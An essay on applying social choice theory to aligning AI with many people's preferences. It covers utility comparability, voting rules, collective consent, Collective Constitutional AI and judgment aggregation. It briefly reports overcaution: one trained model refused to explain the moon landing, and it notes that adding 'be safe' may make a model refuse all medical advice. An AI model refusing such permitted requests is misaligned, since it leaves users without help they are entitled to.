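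The subtractions in this proof also remove the information about who was badly off. Many people object that the utilitarian rule takes no account of how utility is distributed, and d'Aspremont and Gevers observe that the invariance condition already implies this. A rule that cannot compare people's levels of utility cannot give priority to the worst off. Sen gives the example of someone who gets less enjoyment from income than others because of a handicap. A utilitarian would give that person a smaller share of the money to maximise total utility.

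The common unit need not be exact. Sen remarks that one can be confident Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even without being able to match their utilities one to one. He therefore proposed partial comparability, under which a developer would consider every plausible way of setting people's units and rank one option above another only if it has the larger total under all of them. In case I, the cautious answer has the largest total as long as every participant's unit is worth less than six times any other's, which leaves a lot of room for error. In case II, the direct answer is certain to have a larger total than refusal only if the units differ by a factor of less than 1.5.

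Roberts proposes a bolder use of the same incomplete information, in which a developer could assign probabilities to the different ways of setting the units and choose the option with the highest expected total. This always gives an answer, but one that depends on the developer's probabilities. Roberts also sees merit in a compromise that ranks two options only when most of the probability favours one of them.

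### Comparable levels and the worst-off

Comparing levels means knowing who is worse off than whom, but not who gains more. This is also enough to escape Arrow's theorem. Roberts reports that the rules this allows judge each option by one person's utility. If a rule must treat everyone alike, that person is whoever holds a fixed rank, such as the worst-off, the median or the best-off.

In 1976, the economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Steven Strasnick each showed how a further demand for equity leads to the maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst-off person is best off. In Roberts's version of the demand, people with lower utility should get at least as much weight as people with higher utility. Maximin is close to a principle that the philosopher John Rawls defended in *A Theory of Justice*. d'Aspremont and Gevers characterise a refinement, leximin, which compares the second-worst-off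 if the worst-off are tied, the third-worst-off if those are also tied, and so on.

These rules cannot weigh a large loss against a small gain. Suppose that in a society of two, a move from Y to X raises the worse-off person from 1 to 2 and lowers the better-off person from 9 to 8. In a second society of two, the same move raises the worse-off person from 1 to 1.01 and lowers the better-off person from 1,000 to 3. The four numbers come in the same order in both societies, so a rule that compares only levels must favour the worse-off person in both or in neither. In larger groups, leximin puts a tiny gain for the worst-off person ahead of the interests of everyone else combined, which d'Aspremont and Gevers themselves call extreme.

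Comparing levels also fails to separate cases I and II. In both cases, the worst-off people are at 0 under the direct answer and under the refusal. The cautious answer leaves nobody below 0.9 in case I or below 0.1 in case II, so maximin picks it both times. A rule based on the median person's level picks the direct answer both times. No rule that uses only comparisons of levels can separate the cases, because changing every 0.9 to 0.1 and leaving 0 and 1 alone turns case I into case II without changing the order of any two people's levels. Strength of preference can therefore count only if gains are comparable, even though comparable levels are enough to avoid a dictator.

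### Full comparability

A rule that can compare both gains and levels can be utilitarian, leximin, or a compromise between them. One compromise arranges people from worst-off to best-off and gives more weight to those near the bottom before adding up. But many of these compromises violate a condition called separability, which requires that people who are indifferent between two options not affect how those options rank. Blackorby and Bossert describe a 1978 theorem by Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers for societies of at least three people. Suppose a rule satisfies separability, treats everyone alike, ranks an option higher when it benefits someone and harms nobody, and does not always side with the better-off. Then it is either leximin or a rule that always prefers the larger total, though the latter may break ties in its own way.

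Roberts objects that even the compromises are too rigid. Suppose a rule ranks utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good in a society of two, so that a gain of 4 for one person offsets a loss of 2 for the other. Halving all the numbers gives (5, 5) and (4, 7), and adding 5 to each then gives (10, 10) and (9, 12). These changes only alter the common unit and zero, so (10, 10) must also be as good as (9, 12). Similarly, doubling the original numbers and subtracting 10 shows that (10, 10) must be as good as (6, 18).

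The rule therefore requires two units of gain for each unit of loss, however large a gap this creates. A person might reasonably accept that ratio when the inequality is small but require more gain per unit of loss as the gap widens. Full comparability rules this view out. The utilitarian rule and leximin avoid the objection only because they treat inequality the same way however much of it there is. The utilitarian rule always ignores inequality of utility, while maximin and leximin always give the worst-off priority.

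Full comparability also leaves out how well off people are overall. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility changes no comparison, so a rule must treat a choice among destitute people the same way as the same choice among very rich people.

### Comparison with a fixed norm

A fixed norm loosens these restrictions. If zero marks a definite standard of welfare, a rule can tell whether people are above or below it, and by what proportion one person is further from it than another. Blackorby and Bossert report which rules then treat everyone alike and satisfy separability, the Pareto principle and continuity, which prevents tiny changes in utility from causing jumps in the ranking. Each such rule converts every person's utility u into a new number and adds up the results:

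- u^r if u is zero or more
- −β(−u)^r if u is below zero

Here r and β are positive numbers that the rule's designer chooses. Setting both to 1 gives the utilitarian rule. Keeping r at 1 and setting β to 2 makes shortfalls below the norm count double.

With r = ½, the rule adds square roots for people above the norm. It ranks (10, 10) equal to about (9, 11.05), so a gain of only 1.05 for one person offsets a loss of 1 for the other. It also ranks (10, 10) equal to about (1, 28.35), where offsetting a loss of 9 takes a gain of 18.35, roughly two for one. The gain needed per unit of loss now rises with inequality, which full comparability did not allow.

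Even so, the trade-off must stay the same if everyone's distance from the norm doubles. Roberts thinks a really flexible attitude to inequality requires an independent measure that gives every utility number a fixed meaning. Income might provide one. An economist could define a person's utility as the income that would make him as well off as he is now in some standard set of circumstances. These numbers would have a definite meaning, but using them to compare people would rest on a conjecture about how income relates to welfare.

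### When only the order of gains is known

Roberts shows that ranking people's gains and losses by size is much less informative than it seems. Such a ranking sounds like something a developer could produce by asking who cares more. Suppose switching from response Y to response X benefits Ana and harms Ben and Carla, and the developer knows that Ana gains more than Ben loses and that Ben loses more than Carla does.

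The move raises total utility if the gain is 10 and the losses are 3 and 2, but lowers it if the losses are 9 and 8. The order is the same in both cases, so a developer who knows only the order cannot apply the utilitarian rule. Roberts proves that if the decision on each pair of options may use only the order of people's gains and losses on that pair, Arrow's other conditions allow only one kind of rule, which gives equal weight to two people and ignores everybody else. The order is enough for two people because, when they disagree, it shows whether one gains more than the other loses. Roberts comments that in a society of millions, a ruling pair is not much better than a dictator.

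Despite appearances, this is consistent with the theorem that comparable gains allow everyone to count, because that theorem starts with numbers, which other options help to determine. Suppose Ben prefers a response Z to Y by exactly as much as Carla loses in the move from Y to X. Ben's gap between X and Z then equals his own loss plus Carla's, and the developer can compare this one gap with Ana's gain. With enough such options, ranking the gains works as well as measuring them.

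The decision between X and Y then depends partly on facts about Z. Roberts notes that few people realise how much independence the standard approach gives up in this way. A developer therefore cannot rely only on asking who cares more, one pair of responses at a time. Participants also need to judge their gains against reference responses varied enough to measure them.

### What a developer would have to collect

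These theorems start from comparable numbers and do not show how to get them. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond regard this as a serious defect of Sen's approach. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, quote their complaint that the theory assumes its informational basis and does not explain what the comparisons mean. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, acknowledge that an ethical observer must first choose comparable utilities for everyone, and that others may disagree with the choice. In AI training, the developer would be the observer making that choice.

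To use the utilitarian rule, a developer must measure each participant's gains in a common unit. Halpern and colleagues remark that maximising welfare would be immediate with access to participants' cardinal utilities. That is true only if the utilities share a unit, as the doubling in case II shows. The utilities do not need a common zero, so the developer could still ask participants to compare two responses and also ask how much better the preferred one is. Weighted sums would also require a weight for each participant, which the developer cannot get from any answer about the responses.

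Caradonna and Raines set out when an outside good can provide the unit. If adding any amount t of the good to any option always raises everyone's utility by t, whatever they had before, then the good measures all their utilities on one scale. They prove that a planner who uses only the comparisons justified by such a unit, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions, must be a utilitarian. They do not claim that the resulting numbers measure what people feel. Several goods may also pass the test but lead to different collective rankings, and the planner then needs another reason to prefer one unit.

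Money is the obvious candidate for a common unit of preference strength, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) describes an attempt to use it. Five labelers said how much they would pay for the better of two responses, across more than 25,000 combinations of a prompt and two responses. They reported taking about 6 to 10 percent longer per item than when simply choosing. The paper warns that combining several labelers' figures may normalise them improperly. Money is a common unit only if an extra pound is worth the same to everyone, whatever their wealth, and even Robbins accepted that a person values an extra pound less the more he has. If so, richer participants will tend to name larger sums for the same gain in welfare, and adding up the sums will give them more influence.

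A developer may want to protect individuals while maximising total utility. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives training procedures that do this by limiting the harm to any person or group. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, and it tests the procedures on human preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, model responses and trolley problems. To set such a limit, a developer needs a baseline for measuring harm, in addition to the common unit for adding up people's utilities.

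Maximin does not depend on how much a participant prefers one response to another. The developer must instead find out who would be worst off under each response and compare those people. Leximin may require a full ranking of all 300 combinations of a person and a response in the delicate question. Participants can describe their own situations, but someone still has to judge whether one person's situation under a refusal is worse than another's under a direct answer. d'Aspremont and Gevers thought that levels are not really easier to compare than gains once a planner compares people at all, which undercuts one reason for choosing leximin.

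The compromises between the utilitarian rule and leximin require both gains and levels. The square-root rule also requires a zero that every participant understands in the same way, such as "this answer leaves me no better or worse off than no answer at all". Printing a zero in the middle of a scale is not enough, because one participant may take it to mean harmless and another useless.

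## The view that people should grade options on a shared scale

Some theorists want people to judge each option by itself, in words such as "acceptable", "good" and "poor". People understand these words in roughly the same way, but they can read a printed zero differently because a number alone has no shared meaning. A participant who calls a response "acceptable" also conveys something that a ranking leaves out, since she could rank a response first and still find it unacceptable. But she isn't saying how many units of welfare it gives her.

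*Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) illustrates such grades with surveys in which people describe their own health as excellent, very good, good, fair or poor. Statisticians often code these answers as 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, but 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would be just as valid, because only the order of the grades matters. A developer who averages the codes is assuming how far apart the grades are, which no participant specified.

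### Approval voting

The simplest scale has two grades. In approval voting, each participant marks every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. Suppose each of the hundred people judging the delicate question marks every answer they value at 0.5 or more.

| | A (direct) | B (cautious) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals in case I | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Approvals in case II | 60 | 0 | 40 |

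The rankings are the same in both cases, but the approvals are very different. The cautious answer wins in case I and the direct answer in case II. The utilitarian rule picks the same winners, but here nobody had to report a utility.

This result depends on where the line falls. If people accepted only answers worth more than 0.9, the cautious answer would get no approvals in either case. If they accepted anything worth 0.1 or more, it would get a hundred in both. Approval ballots also lose information that rankings contain. In case I, the sixty people who like the direct answer best also accept the cautious one, so their ballots don't show which they prefer.

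Approval voting satisfies Sen's form of independence, since the order of A and B depends only on the marks for A and B. But this assumes that a participant would mark A the same way whatever else she saw. If an outrageous response on the same screen makes A look acceptable, that response influences how A ranks against B.

### Majority judgment

Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki designed majority judgment, a method for longer scales, and have applied it to wines and sporting events.

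1. Every participant gives every option a grade from the same ordered list.
2. For each option, the organiser lines up the grades from worst to best and takes the middle one, or the lower of the two middle ones if the number of grades is even.
3. The option with the highest median grade wins.
4. If two options tie, the organiser removes one copy of the median grade from each, takes the median of what remains, and repeats this until the medians differ.

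If people's values serve as grades, then in case I forty people give the direct answer 0 and sixty give it 1, so its median grade is 1. Everyone gives the cautious answer 0.9, and the refusal's median is 0. Majority judgment therefore picks the direct answer, even though forty people give it the lowest possible grade. It also picks the direct answer in case II. The grades distinguish the two cases, but the difference doesn't change the result here.

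A defender can reply that the gaps between grades have no fixed size, so we can't say that the sixty would lose only a little by moving from "excellent" to "very good". That position is consistent, and the median has a practical advantage, since exaggerated grades move it less than they move an average. But the median also ignores how far below it the lower grades lie. The forty could raise their grade for the direct answer from 0 to 0.8 without changing its median.

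The number of grades on the questionnaire can also determine which response the developer trains the model to give. Suppose the only grades are good, fair and poor, and people call anything worth 0.9 or more "good". In case I, the direct and cautious answers then tie at "good". After twenty removals, the direct answer has forty grades of "good" and forty of "poor", so its lower middle grade is "poor". The cautious answer still has only "good" grades, so it wins. With two grades, majority judgment always gives the same result as approval voting.

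### The scale as information

Morreau and Weymark argue that theorists have overlooked the information in the scale itself. For example, suppose utility is life expectancy, and in a society of two, option X gives scores of 40 and 70 while option Y gives each person 50. A planner wants everyone to live at least 25 years. If both options achieve this, she picks the one with the larger total. Otherwise, she picks the one that is better for its worst-off person.

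If the scores are in years, both people reach 25 under either option, and X wins with a total of 110 years to Y's 100. If the scores are in half-years, X gives the two people 20 and 35 years and Y gives them 25 each, so Y wins because only Y brings both people to 25. The planner's policy is sensible, but Sen's social welfare functional cannot represent it, because the scores are the same in both cases.

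Morreau and Weymark therefore make the scale part of the input. They define a scale as the permitted values, their order, and an interpretation that fixes what each value means. A university, for example, might define an A as outstanding mastery with independence, and a B as the same mastery with only moderate independence. Arrow's independence condition then applies only between profiles that use the same scales. Likewise, a rule is required to ignore a change of unit only if the scale has changed along with the numbers. They call this view scale-dependent welfarism, meaning that the collective ranking depends only on people's utilities and the scales that give those utilities meaning.

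This gives the designer of a rule much more freedom. For one set of scales, she can choose any way of ordering lists of utilities that meets the other conditions, and her choice determines the ordering for every translation of those scales. When the numbers express only an order and nobody can compare them between people, Arrow's theorem normally implies that one person dictates the result. Even then, she can choose a rule that responds to everyone. Morreau and Weymark explain that this does not contradict Arrow, because the meaning of a grade is information that rankings lack.

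By the same reasoning, cases I and II differ even for a rule that compares only levels of welfare. If 0.9 on the scale means "very good" and 0.1 means "hardly better than the worst", the change from 0.9 to 0.1 is a real loss for everyone, and a rule may respond to it.

The argument permits grading but does not provide an interpretation of the grades. Morreau and Weymark only assume that someone has adopted one. They observe that theorists have paid little attention to how to interpret utility numbers, partly because theorists disagree about what well-being is. A shared scale also brings back one kind of comparison between people. Majority judgment needs no common unit, but it treats one person's "good" as the same level as another's.

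### Different lines

One objection is that people have different thresholds for calling a response unacceptable. The survey behind CoVal let participants flag responses as unacceptable, and one of its prompts asked whether people should stop eating beef. Four participants ranked the four responses to that prompt in the same order, but one flagged none of them, two flagged only the lowest-ranked response, and one flagged the two lowest-ranked.

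Balinski and Laraki expect graders to converge over time on a common understanding of their grades. Morreau and Weymark find this intuitively plausible but point out that the theory doesn't formally define what a grade means, so it is hard to say exactly what would converge. Annotators who use a scale once, for half an hour, have little chance to develop the shared understanding that wine judges may well reach after years of tasting together. The developer can help by defining the grades, for instance by telling participants to mark a response unacceptable only if the model should never give it.

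People also don't need to draw the line in exactly the same place. The cautious answer gets more approvals than the direct one in case I as long as 61 of the hundred people accept an answer they value at 0.9, but in case II only if 61 accept an answer they value at 0.1. Approval voting can therefore tolerate dozens of unusually strict or lenient participants in this example, though it would tolerate fewer in a closer contest.

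The objection is also much weaker if a mark is an act of consent. Someone with strict standards who refuses to accept a response has not misused the scale, because how strict her standards are is part of what the developer asked for. She is like a patient who refuses an operation that most people would agree to.

### Collective consent

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) build a theory on this idea. They ask which options a society should tolerate, and leave the choice among those options for later. Each participant assigns a utility to every option and sets her own threshold, accepting every option at or above it. A rule then returns a set of options, which may include all of them or none. The main rules use only the order of each person's utilities and where her threshold falls in that order, so different people's utilities need no common unit.

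The paper considers three reasons to exclude an option. One is that too few people accept it, and the natural rule is then to admit every option that at least a fixed share of participants accept. Dong and colleagues prove that rules of this form are the only ones that judge each option independently of the others, ignore who cast which ballot, treat options alike when everyone values them equally, and never drop an option because one more person accepts it.

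But a count of approvals cannot distinguish scattered, mild disapproval from a united minority that ranks the option near the bottom. The second reason for exclusion protects such minorities. Under a rule called the disapproval veto core, a group S can block option c if no member of S accepts c and

share of all options that every member of S prefers to c > 1 − (size of S) / (number of participants).

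Forty people out of a hundred can block an option that they all reject if they agree that more than 60 percent of the options are better. This protects minorities in proportion to their size, but it can let through an option that nobody accepts. The paper's preferred rule, the approval-weighted veto core, divides the size of the blocking group by the number of people who accept the option, so unpopular options are easier to block. It also excludes any option with no approvals. Every option that survives has the approval of at least half the participants, and small groups gain little extra power. Ten people in a hundred can veto about 11 percent of the options if everyone else accepts those options, compared with 10 percent under the simpler rule.

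The third reason is that a clearly better option exists. If everyone accepts one option, it is hard to justify another that some people reject. The disapproval Smith set applies this idea by comparing options in pairs. Each participant who accepts only one of the two counts as a vote for that option, and each who rejects both counts as a vote for the one she prefers. An option stays in the set if a chain of wins or ties leads from it to every other option.

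With the line at 0.5, these rules give the following results for the delicate question.

| | Case I | Case II |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by at least half | A and B | A |
| Disapproval veto core | B | B |
| Approval-weighted veto core | B | None |
| Disapproval Smith set | B | A |

The preferred rule blocks the direct answer in both cases, because the forty people who reject it all prefer both alternatives. In case II, that leaves no option to admit. A legislature deciding which practices to permit may reasonably permit none of them, but a chatbot that receives a question has to do something, and refusing is one of the options the rule blocked. The developer would have to write a fourth response or use another rule.

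Near-duplicate responses also cause problems for the veto rules. Suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of the direct answer, and everyone values them the same as the original. The forty opponents now prefer only two of the six options, exactly a third, to the direct answer. The approval-weighted rule requires more than a third, so they lose their veto. A simple count of approvals does not have this weakness.

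Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five sets of data, including 319 CoVal prompts. On 50 prompts, the rule that admits every response accepted by at least half the participants let through a response that a united minority could block under the disapproval veto core. On 52 prompts, the disapproval veto core admitted a response that fewer than half the participants accepted. The approval-weighted rule did neither, as the theory guarantees. On 175 prompts there was at least one response that everybody accepted, but on 132 of these the approval-weighted rule also admitted responses that some participants did not accept. Applying the Smith set to the rule's results removed those responses.

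These figures show that the three principles can conflict on real questions about AI responses, but they probably overstate how much people consent to. The researchers treated a response as accepted unless a participant flagged it, and a participant may leave a response unflagged out of haste. In two of the other datasets, on kidney allocation and self-driving cars, no participant said which options were acceptable, and the researchers computed approvals from the weights that people or countries gave to various features. In the surveys on political elections, many people ranked a candidate they rejected above one they accepted, so ranking and acceptability questions do not always measure the same attitude.

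### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project also used a short shared scale in their 2023 public vote on chatbot rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that 1,002 American adults answered "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" to each statement, and could add their own statements only after voting at least 30 times. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but it left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such participants had caused data problems in pilots. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and demands that a constitution could not meet, such as requiring the AI to report illegal activity.

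An algorithm then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it. A statement with 86 percent agreement in both groups scores 0.74. One with 100 percent agreement in the larger group and 60 percent in the smaller also has about 86 percent agreement overall, but scores only 0.60. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first would enter the constitution. The researchers set the cut-off to admit 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution Anthropic had already written, so participants' votes determined how statements ranked but not how many were admitted.

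*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is a little harsh, since a majority cannot get a statement admitted if most of the other group rejects it. But this protects only the groups that the algorithm finds. If a tenth of each group objects to a statement, it still scores 0.81 and gets in, however strongly those people object.

The researchers also had to reword the statements for training, which changed what people had agreed to. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A participant can agree that AI should be respectful without wanting the most respectful response every time. The votes also did not settle what the model should do when two accepted principles conflict, and the researchers left that to the model.

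To measure the effect, they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's and one with Anthropic's. The two documents shared roughly half their ideas, though the public's put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The models scored almost the same on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories. On political questions, its answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans across the whole spectrum, probably because it declined to give opinions more often. Yet when asked why the moon landing was real, it gave an explanation, while the other model refused to answer.

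Everything else in training was the same, so these differences must come from the constitutions. They do not show how faithfully the model followed the public's principles, and the researchers did not directly measure this. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows a specific principle. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) later tested other models on the public constitution's 75 clauses by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rank their responses on each clause. The ranking only compares the models with each other, so the top-ranked model may still follow a clause poorly.

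Later studies have asked for finer grades. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), 50 participants said whether they personally agreed with each principle and whether it suited an AI serving the whole American public. They also rated the principles on five-point scales. Separating the personal and public questions lets someone accept a principle for public use that she would not choose for herself. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes keeping more of the disagreement in the final document by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, though it has tested its process only in simulations.

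## The view that reasons and principles should count

Two people can give a response the same grade for different reasons. Suppose the delicate question is whether a prescribed drug is safe to take with alcohol. Of the forty people who want the chatbot to refuse, twenty think it will get the facts wrong, and twenty think only a doctor should give such advice. Their rankings, scores and grades are identical. If the developer later releases a far more accurate model, the people who worried about errors may want a direct answer, while those who think the advice should come from a doctor will still want a refusal. More precise scores would not help the developer predict this difference.

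Developers collect guidance on a few hundred or a few thousand prompts and then release a model that will answer millions of others. Some theorists therefore want participants to say why they prefer a response, or to judge the principles behind it.

### What a preference leaves out

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept because it only ranks one option above another. The same recorded preference can reflect a habit, a liking, or a considered judgment that the option is better. Concepts such as "honest" and "helpful" are "thick" because they describe a response as well as evaluate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a developer who doesn't know people's reasons is unlikely to extend their preferences to new options in ways those people would endorse.

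They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several standards, combines the results into an overall preference where she can, and then acts. The second stage sometimes fails. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom may be unable to say which is better overall. If a questionnaire forces her to pick one, a reward model will treat her answer like any other preference.

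Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that annotators in RLHF usually apply a standard, such as harmlessness, rather than report what they would like as users. The two can differ. Most people might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but this doesn't show that they think a model should write them.

A defender of comparisons can reply that a reward model may learn which features matter without anyone naming them. Showing the forty people drug advice of varying accuracy would have revealed who cared about errors, but the developer would have had to suspect beforehand that accuracy mattered. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this point generally in *Full-Stack Alignment*. There are infinitely many possible comparisons. Finding out whether someone values integrity means asking about particular conflicts, such as truth against kindness, and choosing the right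 ones requires some idea of what integrity is.

Supporters of this view mainly object that preferences mix values with everything else that affects a choice, including addiction, fashion and social pressure. If someone puts career before relationships, that choice doesn't show whether she is ambitious or giving in to her family. Economists have tried to exclude choices distorted by addiction or bias, but they can't determine what counts as a distortion from preferences alone.

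Edelman and colleagues are almost as critical of values written as ordinary text, including constitutions and OpenAI's Model Spec. If a constitution tells a model to be helpful and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the model could give the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or compromise by explaining the concepts. Adding "but be safe" to a constitution after an accident may make the model refuse all medical advice. Participants can also write slogans such as "Family Values", which may express loyalty to a political side or a real concern about children.

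Some researchers recommend "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold, much as grammar restricts how people form sentences but not what opinions they express. A system might accept only criteria that people regard as part of living well, or only norms that a community actually follows. It might also require a value to hold up from several points of view, or to improve on a value that someone held before.

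Edelman and colleagues concede that the approach is "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their best-developed example expresses values in words that a language model must interpret. A developer could avoid much of the trouble with the exam by writing "help students work out answers for themselves", which is ordinary text. The example therefore supports writing more specific instructions, but it doesn't show that they need a special structure.

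### Preferences derived from reasons

Franz Dietrich and Christian List have formalized the idea mathematically. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (2018) traces their theory to a gap they noticed between philosophers, who explain actions by reasons and arguments, and decision theorists, who use only beliefs and preferences.

In Dietrich and List's theory, only some of an option's properties matter to a given person at a given time. The person ranks combinations of properties and prefers the option with the higher-ranked combination of properties that matter to them.

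Suppose a direct answer is informative and risky, while a refusal is neither. A participant ranks "informative" above "neither", and "neither" above "informative and risky". If she considers only information, she prefers the direct answer. Once she also considers risk, she prefers the refusal, even though her ranking of combinations hasn't changed. This is one way discussion can change people's preferences without changing their underlying values.

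Osherson and Weinstein (2012), in *Quantified preference logic*, similarly define preference relative to a set of reasons. Someone might prefer dinner with both Barack Obama and Mitt Romney to dinner with Obama alone for the sake of lively conversation, but prefer Obama alone for the chance to influence policy. Taking both reasons into account, she may prefer Obama alone.

Knowing how a person ranks combinations of properties lets a developer predict her preferences about responses nobody has seen. If the participant in the drug example values information and also wants to avoid risk, she would rank an informative answer without the risk above both the direct answer and the refusal. But ten properties make 1,024 combinations, far too many to ask about, so the developer must assume some regularity, for example that each property adds or subtracts a fixed amount from a response's score. That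 assumption fails when properties interact, as when a joke improves a casual answer but ruins a condolence message.

### When majorities accept the premises but reject the conclusion

Groups can also contradict themselves when they vote on reasons. Suppose three participants agree that a model should answer a certain request if and only if the user's purpose is legitimate and the risk is low, but they disagree about whether those conditions hold.

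| | The purpose is legitimate | The risk is low | The model should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Participant 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Participant 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority can accept two conditions and reject what follows from them, even when each participant's judgments are consistent. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem, which became known as the doctrinal paradox, in 1986 for a court of three judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if the contract forbade an action and the defendant took it. A majority of judges can accept each condition while a different majority finds the defendant not liable.

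It led to the study of judgment aggregation, which concerns ways of combining people's yes-or-no judgments on connected statements. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved the first general impossibility theorem about it in 2002. They considered four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule must work for every combination of judgments in which each person answers every question consistently.
- Collective rationality: the group's judgments must also be consistent and answer every question.
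- Anonymity: it must not matter who holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: whether the group accepts a statement must depend only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

If the questions include two independent statements and the statement that both are true, no rule meets all four conditions.

The table shows why for three people. Two accept that the purpose is legitimate, two accept that the risk is low, and two accept that the model should not answer. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat all three statements alike, since each has two supporters. The group contradicts itself if it accepts all three, and also if it rejects all three, because it must then hold that the purpose is illegitimate and the risk is high, but that the model should answer anyway.

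Later work showed that the impossibility remains even if the rule may treat people differently, as long as it has no dictator. The majority cycle behind Arrow's theorem is a case of the same problem. If the three statements are "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "A is better than C", the three people in that cycle give the same pattern of yes and no answers as in the table above. Collecting reasons therefore doesn't get around Arrow's problem in the way that comparable utilities do, and it gives the group more statements on which its majorities can conflict.

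### Voting on premises or on conclusions

A group can escape the contradiction by voting only on the two conditions and deducing the conclusion from them, in which case the model answers. This premise-based rule gives up systematicity, because it ignores what people think about the conclusion. Under a conclusion-based rule, the group votes only on whether the model should answer, and the model refuses. The group then has no collective view on the conditions, and so no agreed reason for refusing.

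Developers already use both approaches, though they don't describe them this way. Annotators in ordinary RLHF vote on conclusions, since they compare responses without giving reasons. The Americans who voted on Anthropic's public constitution voted on premises, and a model then derived its behavior from them. Such a model can behave in ways that most people reject even when it follows principles that most of them accept.

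The outcome can be worse than in the table. Suppose a model should answer only if three conditions hold, and each of three participants rejects a different one. Each condition has a two-to-one majority in its favor, so the model answers under a premise-based rule, even though all three participants think it should refuse.

The case for voting on premises is strongest when the questions have correct answers. Suppose both conditions in the table hold, and each participant judges each condition correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of the other condition and of the other participants. With three participants, majority votes on each condition get both right 61 percent of the time. A single participant gets both right 49 percent of the time, so a majority vote on the conclusion is right slightly less than half the time. The gap grows with more participants. With 1,001, the premise-based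 rule is almost always right, while the vote on the conclusion is right about 26 percent of the time.

The premise-based rule loses its advantage when the risk is actually high. With three participants, it wrongly leads the model to answer in 17 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for the conclusion-based rule. Larger groups would rarely make either mistake, but only if people's errors are independent, which is doubtful for people who have read the same news.

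If the participants have authority to decide the matter, accuracy is not the main concern. Participants 2 and 3 both said the model should not answer, so a developer who makes it answer needs to explain why their views on the conditions count for more than their views on the decision. Asking about the conditions also gives participant 2 a reason to misreport, since she can make the model refuse by denying that the purpose is legitimate.

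### Principles as voters

Conitzer and colleagues suggest a way for developers to use both rankings and reasons. Each participant ranks several responses and justifies the ranking by saying how well each response satisfies principles from a fixed menu. The developer trains one system for each principle to rate responses by that principle alone, and another system to combine those ratings into an overall rating. When the model chooses a response, each principle's ratings are treated as a vote.

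Conitzer and colleagues propose this but report no experiment. A fixed menu is practical because everyone's reasons use the same vocabulary and nobody has to write well. But a participant whose real reason is missing from the menu must leave it out or choose something close to it.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies a similar arrangement mathematically. It treats principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as voters, and assumes that each corresponds to a direction in the space a model uses to represent responses. It argues that this assumption is more realistic for a few principles than for many human annotators, and that conditions such as the Pareto principle matter more when the voters are principles. If one response is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another, it is hard to see why a model should prefer the other.

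Arrow's theorem doesn't require voters to be human, so three principles can produce a majority cycle just as three people can. Someone must also decide how much each principle counts. Few people would want "be concise" to count as much as "do not help anyone build a weapon". In Conitzer and colleagues' design, the system learns the weights from participants' rankings. But participants who agree completely on how helpful and how risky each response is may still disagree about how much risk is worth accepting. The developer then faces the original problem of combining people's opinions, this time about the weights.

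### The moral graph

In another design, people compare values directly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines a value as a criterion that people use in choosing and that is not merely a means to something else. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

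They recruited 500 people representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The process then had three steps.

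1. OpenAI's GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If she gave a slogan or a rule, it asked what good thing the rule protected, or when she had lived by it herself. It then wrote a "values card" listing what a person with this value pays attention to, which she could edit.
2. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser.
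3. Where most people agreed that one value was wiser than another in a given context, the researchers drew an arrow between the two. They called the result a moral graph.

Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm known for ranking web pages. Suppose people judge value A wiser than value B, and value D wiser than A. A simple count gives A and D one vote each. PageRank also passes some of the support A received from B on to D, so D ranks higher. They compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know and then following the chain of recommendations.

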